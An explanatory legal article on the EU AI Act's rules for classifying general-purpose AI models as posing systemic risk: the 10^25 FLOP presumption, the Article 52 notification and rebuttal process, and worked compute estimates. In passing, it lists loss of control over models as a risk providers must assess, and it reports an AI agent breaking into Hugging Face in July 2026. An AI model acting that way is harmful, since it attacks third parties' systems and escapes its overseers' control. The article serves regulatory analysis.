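# Classifying General-Purpose AI Models as Posing Systemic Risk under the EU AI Act

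## What the systemic-risk category is and what follows from it

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. One chapter covers the general-purpose AI models on which many of those products run. Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market must document it and have a policy for respecting copyright. A smaller group of these models is classified as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short). Their providers must also test the models, identify and reduce risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents, and secure the models against attack.

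### Models and systems

A model is the product of training. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts as it processes data, and an architecture, the pattern of calculations that uses those numbers. A system is a model plus whatever makes it usable. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) makes roughly this distinction and includes an interface for inputs and outputs among the parts that a system adds.

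ChatGPT is a system built around a model. In early 2023 that model was GPT-3.5, and its developer, OpenAI, had added a chat window, user accounts and the rest of the service. Other companies could build their own products on the same model. That spring the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, then lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may still have been embedded in the model, and changing the product would not remove it.

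Lawyers have worked less with the concept of an AI model than with that of an AI system. The same review covered more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, along with the academic literature. It found few definitions of "AI model", and those were often derived from definitions of AI systems. The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" on its own.

If a company builds its own model into a product on the EU market, the model counts as being on the market too, and the duties for models apply on top of those for systems. This comes from a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble), which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, reproduces in its online edition of the Act. The recital exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but this exemption does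 not cover systemic-risk models.

### The three definitions

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, defines the legal terms. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many downstream systems or applications, regardless of how the provider releases it. The definition excludes models still in research, development or prototyping until they reach the market. The provider is whoever, European or not, develops the model or has it developed and places it on the market under its own name, for money or for free.

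High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose AI models. The standard is relative to other models rather than a fixed list of tasks, so it rises whenever somebody releases a stronger model. An unchanged model that was at the frontier in 2024 may be far behind it in 2026. The comparison also depends on what people have measured, because the definition refers to "recorded" capabilities.

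Systemic risk has a longer definition, which breaks into three conditions:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, the sequence of businesses that build on a model and on one another's products.

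"Reasonably foreseeable" means that the harm need not have happened yet. The third condition explains much of the concern with models in particular, because a flaw in one model can appear in every product built on it.

The first condition is the contentious one. Read strictly, it limits the category to frontier models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, states that some models short of the state of the art may also pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks). The experts who drafted the safety rules in the Code of Practice, a voluntary code for model providers, read the definition more narrowly. In a statement at the start of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had assumed while drafting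 that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties, and they urged the Commission to limit those duties to risks specific to the frontier.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

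### Why the Act has a tier for models

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act regulated AI systems by their intended use. Systems for grading exams or screening migrants would face strict rules, while spam filters would face almost none. This approach didn't suit ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022 while legislators were still working on the text, because its underlying model had no single intended use. The proposal would also have placed most of the legal burden on companies building on the model, even though its developer knew the most about how it worked.

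The European Parliament therefore asked in 2023 for duties on the developers of such models. France, Germany and Italy resisted late that year, arguing for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The political agreement of December 2023 settled on two tiers, with documentation duties for general-purpose models generally and safety duties for the few with the greatest potential for harm. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, attributes the split to that potential for harm. The split also made agreement easier, since a small European developer could expect to stay in the lower tier.

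### What classification changes

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's text as amended to 27 July 2026, sets four basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must keep technical documentation, including an account of training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used in training.

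Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and if the weights, the architecture and information on usage are public. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, so their providers must provide the full documentation even if anyone can download the weights.

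*Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, adds further duties. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

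The remaining duty is to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

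The duty to report nonetheless falls on the provider of the *model*, which may have to find out about harm that occurred in another company's product. According to one of the Code's recitals, the relevant information is often scattered and may have disappeared by the time a provider learns of an incident, so the Code has providers start keeping track beforehand.

### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short and may not tell a provider what counts as a state-of-the-art evaluation. The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains this. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code's three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are open to all providers of general-purpose AI models, while the Safety and Security chapter concerns only providers of systemic-risk models.

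Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission (2025) promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. The Code is meant to serve until European harmonised standards exist. Under Article 55, following those standards will give a provider a formal presumption of conformity, which following the Code does not.

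Under the safety chapter, a signatory works through a cycle before it places a model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each of them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again, and it may go ahead only when the answer is yes. It also sends the regulator a report that justifies the decision. Some of the risks to examine depend on the model, but the chapter names four that every signatory must consider:

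- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.** The model could make it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, make an attack much worse, or contribute to an accident.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities automatically.
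- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

These risks can overlap in a single event. In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), experts saw the break-in as an example of both loss of control and cyber offence.

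The first list of signatories, dated 1 August 2025, had 26 companies, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta has signed none of the Code. TechInformed reported that the company had complained that the Code was too restrictive and set Europe "down the wrong path". No Chinese developers are on the list.

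A signature does not show whether a company has a systemic-risk model, because firms with much smaller models can also sign the whole Code. A second code, on labelling AI-generated content, has a separate list of signatories. More than 180 organisations had signed it by August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). De Biase (2026) reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that Meta did accept this second code.

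### Dates and authorities

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but there was little to enforce them in the first year because the powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines began only on 2 August 2026. Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This is a large concession because models age quickly. The transition period covers OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the safety chapter's drafters named in July 2025 as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market.

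The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office, which is legally a function of the Commission and not a separate agency. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff in July 2026. Each member state also has national authorities, including market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law and can order corrections. Broadly, the AI Office supervises models and the national authorities supervise systems, but the Digital Omnibus, the amending regulation of July 2026, also gave the AI Office sole charge of some systems.

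### What the regulator has to infer

The heavier duties depend on a model's capabilities, or on an equivalent impact, and officials can observe neither directly. Testers can discover a capability only by trying to get the model to perform a task. If they fail, the model may be incapable of the task, or they may not have tried hard enough. Impact is spread across many products and users, and much of it lies in the future. The regulator therefore has to rely on proxies: the amount of computation used in training, scores on standard tests, trials of dangerous abilities, and user counts.

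Classification is harder because the best evidence tends to arrive after the decision has been made. Article 55 requires a provider to run state-of-the-art evaluations only once its model is in the category. For a model outside the category, an ordinary provider must at least keep a record of its testing and produce it on request. Open-source providers are exempt from this duty unless their model poses systemic risk, so the records that would help establish that risk may not exist.

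If the regulator overlooks a model that poses systemic risk, the provider has no duty under Article 55 to find out whether the model helps people build weapons. A provider whose model is wrongly classified must pay for evaluations, reports and security, even though the model adds nothing to what others can already do. Once a model is classified, the Code requires signatories to leave a safety margin when deciding whether its risks are acceptable, partly in case their evaluations missed some of what the model can do. Article 51 has no such margin for the decision to classify. It refers to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" but does not specify how good a measurement must be to support a legal finding about a model's capabilities.

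## The legal tests and the procedure for applying them

Article 51(1) provides two ways to classify a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk, which differ mainly in who has to act first. Under point (a), a model qualifies as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, whether or not any official has looked at it, and its provider must recognise this and notify the Commission. Under point (b), nothing changes for the provider until the Commission makes a decision about that model, using the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act.

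### The compute presumption

The Act does not specify a test for comparing a model with the most advanced ones. It provides the 10^25 FLOP presumption as a shortcut, which holds unless the provider disproves it. To apply the presumption, an official needs only the model's training compute, which the provider can usually estimate before training begins.

A model trained with less compute than the presumption requires can still meet point (a) if it is as capable as the most advanced models. But according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider currently has to notify the Commission only if its model reaches the compute threshold, or if it modifies another provider's highly capable model heavily enough to cross a separate threshold.

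If a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP has abilities equal to those of the best models, then on the Commission's own reading it is in the systemic-risk category from the moment it has those abilities, and its provider has all the safety duties. But the provider has no duty to notify the Commission and no official test for determining whether its model is in the category. In practice, the Commission would have to discover the model and designate it.

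The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that ignores them is likely to face a dispute.

### The seven criteria for designation

Annex XIII lists what the Commission must take into account when it decides whether a model is equivalent to one with high-impact capabilities.

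| Criterion | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | The provider's technical documentation, or a direct count if the weights are public |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens (the word fragments a model processes) | The provider's data records; size is a count, while quality needs a judgement about sources and filtering |
| (c) Training compute, or a combination of stand-ins such as estimated cost, time or energy use | Hardware logs, or bills and energy figures where there are no logs |
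| (d) Input and output modalities (text, images and so on), the state of the art for each, and special types of data such as biological sequences | Product specifications and a comparison with the best models of the same kind |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including the range of tasks the model can do without further training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use | Test results, with a record of how the testers set the model up |
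| (f) High impact on the internal market through reach, which the Act presumes at 10,000 registered business users established in the EU | Customer records from the provider and from companies that resell access |
| (g) Number of registered end users | Account data |

Parameters, data and compute are inputs, and a developer can use large amounts of all three and still produce a mediocre model. Evaluations bear more directly on the legal question of whether a model has high-impact capabilities. User numbers are weak evidence of capability, but they may indicate how far a fault would spread. The provider holds most of this evidence, so a regulator building a case against a reluctant provider would start with published test results and whatever it could estimate without the provider's help.

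The annex does not weight its seven criteria, set a passing score or require a model to meet all of them. Having 10,000 business users establishes only that a model has a high impact through its reach. The Commission must still conclude that this impact is "equivalent" under point (b), which is awkward because point (b) refers to capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in point (a), and point (a) mentions only capabilities. A recital helps a little by treating significant impact on the internal market through reach as an alternative to high capabilities, but it does not specify how much reach makes up for a given shortfall in capability.

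Designation matters most for models that are influential without being large. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, warn that a compute threshold may overlook smaller systems deeply embedded in critical infrastructure while catching expensive models that few people depend on. The Commission can use Annex XIII to designate models the threshold misses, but it must rely on providers to contest the presumption for models the threshold wrongly catches.

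### A notification from start to finish

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's text as amended to 27 July 2026, sets out the procedure. Suppose that Larch, a fictional Canadian company, plans to sell a new model in the EU.

On 1 February 2027, before the main training run, Larch estimates that it will use 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP in total. This is below the threshold, so Larch need not notify anyone. Under the Commission's guidelines, it should keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use during training and for the rest of the model's life.

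On 3 May, Larch decides to train for longer, which will bring the total to 1.3 × 10^25. The model has not yet passed the threshold, but Larch now knows that it will. Article 52 requires notification "without delay" and within two weeks, so Larch must notify by 17 May at the latest. It sends the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform that the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* requires providers to use for such documents. Larch gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and explains how it calculated the estimate, including any approximations.

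If Larch has signed the Code's safety chapter, it must meet a second deadline for confirming its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, a signatory must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying and at least two weeks before release. For Larch, the four weeks end on 14 June.

Larch believes that its model will be well behind the frontier. Article 52(2) allows it to argue this "with its notification", so its arguments must also be ready by 17 May. The model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP on 7 June, and from that day Larch has the duties of a systemic-risk provider, even while the Commission considers its arguments.

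Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer. If it sends Larch a draft rejection on 1 July, Larch can inspect the file and respond before the Commission takes a final decision, with reasons, on 2 September. A final rejection confirms duties that have applied since 7 June. If the Commission instead accepts the arguments, the duties end when Larch learns of the decision. Larch would then have to notify again if the facts behind the acceptance changed substantially, or if it discovered that its information had been seriously incomplete or misleading.

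If Larch never notified the Commission and the AI Office learned about the model in January 2028, the Commission could designate the model, and the duties would date back to 7 June 2027. Larch would also risk a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The timeline is different for a model that the Commission designates under Annex XIII. If the Commission informs another company of such a designation on 1 March 2028, the duties apply only from that day. The company can request reassessment from 1 September 2028, six months after the decision, but it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission reassesses the model and maintains the designation on 1 December 2028, the company must wait until 1 June 2029 to ask again.

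### What counts as a rebuttal

The burden of proof depends on how the model came into the category. If a model has crossed the compute threshold, its provider must produce evidence that it does not belong in the category. For a designation under Annex XIII, the Commission must make the case for equivalence. Once it has done so, the provider must show what has changed since.

The Act requires a provider to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines add that arguments against the presumption must "manifestly" call it into question. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, uses the same demanding word for companies trying to rebut their classification as "gatekeepers". A provider with strong results on some tests and weak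 results on others would probably fail to rebut the presumption.

The most promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission expects to see benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. It strongly advises providers to add anything else that bears on capability, such as:

- the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training examples
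- how the provider selected and processed the data, and how it trained the model
- the kinds of input and output, the tools the model is likely to use, and how much text it can handle at once

The Commission will weigh this against the amount of compute, including how far it exceeds the threshold. The argument is therefore easier to make at Larch's 1.3 × 10^25 than it would be at 10^26.

The Commission does not count safeguards when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. If a provider has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, or plans to put filters around it, the Commission regards the risk as still present and the safeguards as part of managing it. This seems sensible, since users can get around refusals, and anyone who has the weights can often remove them with further training. It also prevents a provider from using its safeguards to escape the duty to maintain them.

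Notification may be due before training starts, so a provider may have to argue about the abilities of a model that does not yet exist. The guidelines allow forecasts based on scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller training runs, but a forecast can miss abilities that appear only in the finished model. A provider that wants to stay out of the category also has little reason to search hard for such abilities. The guidelines set no minimum standard for eliciting a model's abilities in a rebuttal, so a low score could result from poor testing rather than a lack of ability.

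### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Commission can start a designation on its own initiative, but the scientific panel of independent experts provided for in Article 68 can also help identify models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the panel up to 60 members, who serve for two years and can be reappointed. The Commission must select one to three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided that there are suitable applicants. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries.

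The European Commission names all 60 experts on its page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026. Forty-nine are nationals of EU countries, Iceland or Norway, just above the minimum of 48. The others include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland is the chair, and Nicolas Moës of Belgium is the vice-chair. Most members work at universities, and the rest work in public bodies, independent research or civil society. Members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish declarations of interest.

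The European Commission's text of *Article 90* allows the panel to send the AI Office a qualified alert if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must give a point of contact at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

Panel members can start work on an alert at any time. Issuing it requires a simple majority of the whole panel, so with 60 members at least 31 must vote in favour. The AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert, counted from the day it is complete. If the office asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it.

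This is a deadline for deciding whether to investigate. Under the implementing regulation, the AI Office must either close the alert or use its powers to request information, evaluate the model or demand corrective measures. The regulation sets no time limit for the Commission to decide on designation. Article 51 of the Act refers to qualified alerts in general, while Article 52(4) cites only alerts about a concrete risk and omits alerts that a model meets the conditions of Article 51. This mismatch probably matters little, because the Commission can designate on its own initiative after reading either kind of alert.

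A larger limitation is that the panel cannot compel a provider to hand over documents. A rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, can ask the Commission to do so if at least a third of the panel agrees, which currently means 20 members. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information, and the AI Office can refuse. Lack of pay may be another obstacle, since the regulation provides pay only for tasks the AI Office has requested. Experts who prepare an alert on their own initiative would apparently work unpaid, and largely from public information.

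### Are high-impact capabilities enough?

Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it meets "any of the following conditions", one of which is having high-impact capabilities. On a plain reading, a model with these capabilities qualifies without separate proof that it poses a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues concede that the text looks this way at first glance, but argue that the model must also meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, because the Act sets out that definition in its own article, with its own conditions about significant impact and spread through the value chain. They add that if capabilities were sufficient, any frontier model would count as systemically risky, even one that posed no such risk, such as a model with near-perfect guardrails.

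The example is weak against the Commission's position, because the guidelines rule out safeguards as a ground for leaving the category. The argument from the structure of the Act is better, because the Act calls the category "models with systemic risk" and it would be odd if the risk played no part in deciding which models fall into it.

Systemic risk does matter, however, under Article 52(2), which allows a provider to show that a model poses no such risk "although it meets that requirement". If the risk were a condition for entering the category, a model without it would never have met the requirement, and the provider would not need this exception. A recital and the European Commission also both describe the compute threshold as creating a presumption of systemic risk itself. The best reading of the text is therefore that high capabilities bring a model into the category and that the provider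 can get it out by proving that the risk is absent. No court has yet ruled on this.

The disagreement affects what evidence the Commission and the provider would each need. If Hacker and colleagues are right, the Commission might have to show likely harm and spread for every contested model, including those above 10^25 FLOP. On the other reading, it could rely on the compute figure and leave the provider to argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The guidelines accept that a highly capable model might exceptionally pose no such risk, but they give no example of an argument that would succeed.

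Hacker and colleagues consider three meanings of the requirement that a systemic risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. The first is that the *type* of risk must be unique to frontier models, which might exclude cyberattacks and disinformation because older models can assist with both. The second is that the capability behind the risk need only be *present* in frontier models, which would cover almost anything, including ordinary text generation. The third is that the *level* of risk must be significantly higher at the frontier. They would prefer a broader law but accept that the third meaning best fits the existing one. Applying that meaning would require comparative evidence. A test showing that a new model helps novices with a dangerous task would be weak evidence of specificity unless novices using an older model had attempted the same task.

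### Does "most advanced" move with the frontier?

The European Commission says in its guidelines that it expects the level that counts as high-impact capabilities to change as capabilities increase. Its questions and answers likewise refer to the most advanced models "at any given point in time".

The chairs of the Code's safety chapter relied on this interpretation when they assumed 5 to 15 providers. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they say that 10^25 FLOP may have been a suitable threshold when it covered a handful of models. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years. Those models need not come from hundreds of providers, since a large company may release several a year. But it would be hard to describe all of them as the most advanced. Among other remedies, the chairs proposed raising the threshold, adding capability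 thresholds, and creating a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption.

The chairs' statement is good evidence of what they thought the Code was for, and it helps explain why the Code's duties are so extensive. It is weaker evidence of what the Act means, because the chairs wrote it after the legislators had finished and the Commission has not adopted their number.

Older models don't necessarily drop out of the category if the bar rises. The compute presumption stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it. A provider can present a rebuttal only with its notification, and under the guidelines the Commission compares the model with its rivals "at the time of notification". Only providers of models designated under Annex XIII have a right to reassessment. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines describe how a model that entered the category through the compute presumption in 2026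 would leave it, even if dozens of others had overtaken it by 2029. A model that the Commission designated could leave more easily, since a large advance at the frontier might well count as a new reason for reassessment.

Hacker and colleagues object to a bar that moves with the most advanced models, which they call a "moving target problem". A model could lose its classification because somebody released a better one, even if its own risks and uses had not changed. They also point out that if progress stalled and many models clustered together, it would be unclear which were the most advanced. The EU's Digital Services Act avoids both difficulties because it identifies large platforms by a fixed number of users.

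There is a reasonable case for removing older models from the systemic-risk category if newer ones can do everything they can and are just as available, since regulating the older models would then achieve little. But an old model whose weights anyone can download may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one behind filters and account checks. The definition is based only on capabilities, not availability, so the Commission would have to rely on Annex XIII to keep such a model in the category.

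### Changing the thresholds

The Commission can change some of these rules without new legislation by adopting delegated acts, which amend or supplement limited parts of a law. Article 51(3) allows it to amend the classification thresholds and supplement benchmarks and indicators, so that the thresholds keep up with developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Article 52(4) allows it to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII.

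The first of these powers is also a duty: the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts when they are necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, although the Act lets the Commission judge when that is. The Commission could raise or lower the compute figure, or supplement it with test scores. It could not use these powers to change the definitions of high-impact capabilities or systemic risk, so settling whether capabilities alone are enough for classification would take a court ruling or an amendment to the Act.

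Under Article 97, the Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts a new threshold. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three months. A threshold is therefore easier to change than a law, but several new frontier models can appear in half a year.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre did some of the groundwork through a pool of experts on classification, which ran from September 2024 to June 2025. JRC (2025) lists six resulting reports, including one on compute thresholds and another proposing a framework for categorising models. But in February 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported on an internal document in which the Commission had moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models down its list of priorities for the year.

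### The public record in December 2026

No delegated act had changed the 10^25 threshold by 27 July 2026, the date of the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 51. No later change appears in the record, though the record is less complete for the months since. An act adopted after early September could not have taken effect by early December unless Parliament and the Council had both told the Commission that they would not object.

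There is also no public record of a designation or a successful rebuttal. The Commission has begun to use its other powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes formal requests for information that the AI Office sent to providers on 29 August 2026. The AI Office uses such requests to check compliance, and they do not classify a model.

The list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires cannot be found either. The Commission "shall ensure" that a list is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information, but the Act sets no date for this. Confidentiality might justify omitting a model still in training, but it is harder to see how it would justify omitting a flagship product that its provider has advertised around the world.

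A model above the compute threshold enters the category without any decision, so the category may have members even though no model has been designated. Some rebuttals may have succeeded or failed in private, since providers submit them confidentially and Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its answers. Without a list or a published decision, companies cannot look up whether a model they might build on is in the category, and outsiders have no example of how the Commission decides which models are the "most advanced".

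## Training compute as evidence

Until the Commission publishes a list or a decision, training compute is the best evidence of which models are in the systemic-risk category. It is the number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that computers perform while training a model. The Act's threshold is 10^25 operations, or ten million billion billion.

### Why the Act counts operations

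A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its developer can measure the prediction error. This error falls fairly steadily as training compute grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) show this pattern across 231 language models in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the JRC.

Compute is less closely linked to performance on the tasks people want a model to do. According to the same study, it correlates weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. A very large training run is therefore reasonable evidence that a model is broadly capable, but poor evidence that it can help with a particular kind of attack.

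Training compute can also be estimated before a model exists, unlike results from benchmarks and safety tests, because developers have to reserve chips and settle the model's design before the main training run. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before that run that its model will cross the threshold.

The European Commission favours compute in its guidelines partly because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number. One example model in the guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

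Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP of training compute costs about $7 million, so the threshold mostly affects well-funded companies. Counting operations also leaves less room for dispute than judging how dangerous a model is, although people can still disagree about which operations to count.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) concluded that compute was the most suitable metric available for identifying models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. Lennart Heim also co-wrote the JRC study, so the two endorsements are not independent. The Act sets a more demanding standard, as Recital 111 requires thresholds to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. The recital is reproduced in *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the rules on models.

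### Two ways to estimate the total

Providers may use any method of estimation, but the Commission's guidelines describe two. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip could perform in ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60%. Utilisation falls short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.

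The architecture-based method starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The 6 comes from the two parts of a training step. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

The guidelines give this short formula only for some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters. The guidelines' more general formula, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, should give the same result.

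The short formula leaves out some operations, mainly those whose number grows with the length of the text, but this usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

### What counts towards the threshold

The presumption applies to "cumulative" compute, which covers more than the main training run. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

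| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The main training run, and later training that changes the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic (machine-made) training data that is not public, including samples the provider throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose abilities the provider passes on to this one | No |
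| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs during training | No |
| Safety tests, and experiments whose results the provider discards | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Generating training data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, more than 500 times the roughly 10^11 FLOP needed to train on it. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but developers now train language models in a partly similar way.

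Erben and colleagues recommended leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, while acknowledging that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission followed the recital for private data but excluded public data, because a provider may be unable to distinguish machine-made text on the internet from other text. The exclusion creates an odd incentive for a company to publish the data it has generated, since doing so could apparently lower its compute total.

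### A model close to the line

Suppose that Alder, a fictional company, trains a model with 150 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The architecture-based estimate is:

6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Alder used 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, close to that of Nvidia's widely used H100, and Alder achieved 35% utilisation. The hardware-based estimate is:

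10^4 × 2,592,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Both estimates are below the threshold. Alder then improves the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and further training makes the successful approaches more likely. Generating 2 trillion tokens of attempts, at two operations per parameter per token, takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Training on half of those tokens, at six operations per parameter per token, takes another 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Reinforcement learning adds 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

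| What Alder counts | Total FLOP | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The main run | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| The main run and training on the attempts | 9.9 × 10^24 | No |
| The main run and all the reinforcement learning | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |

The last total seems to be the right one under the guidelines, because the attempts are private synthetic data that contributed to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues proposed a more lenient rule, which the Commission did not adopt. Under their rule, providers would not have to track minor techniques in detail if these together used less than 20% of total compute. Reinforcement learning accounts for about 14% of Alder's total, so Alder might have stayed below the threshold under that rule.

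The guidelines require an estimate that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. If Alder reports 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, the true total could be from about 7.4 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25. If it had reported 9.0 × 10^24, the range would be 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be on the other side of the 10^25 threshold.

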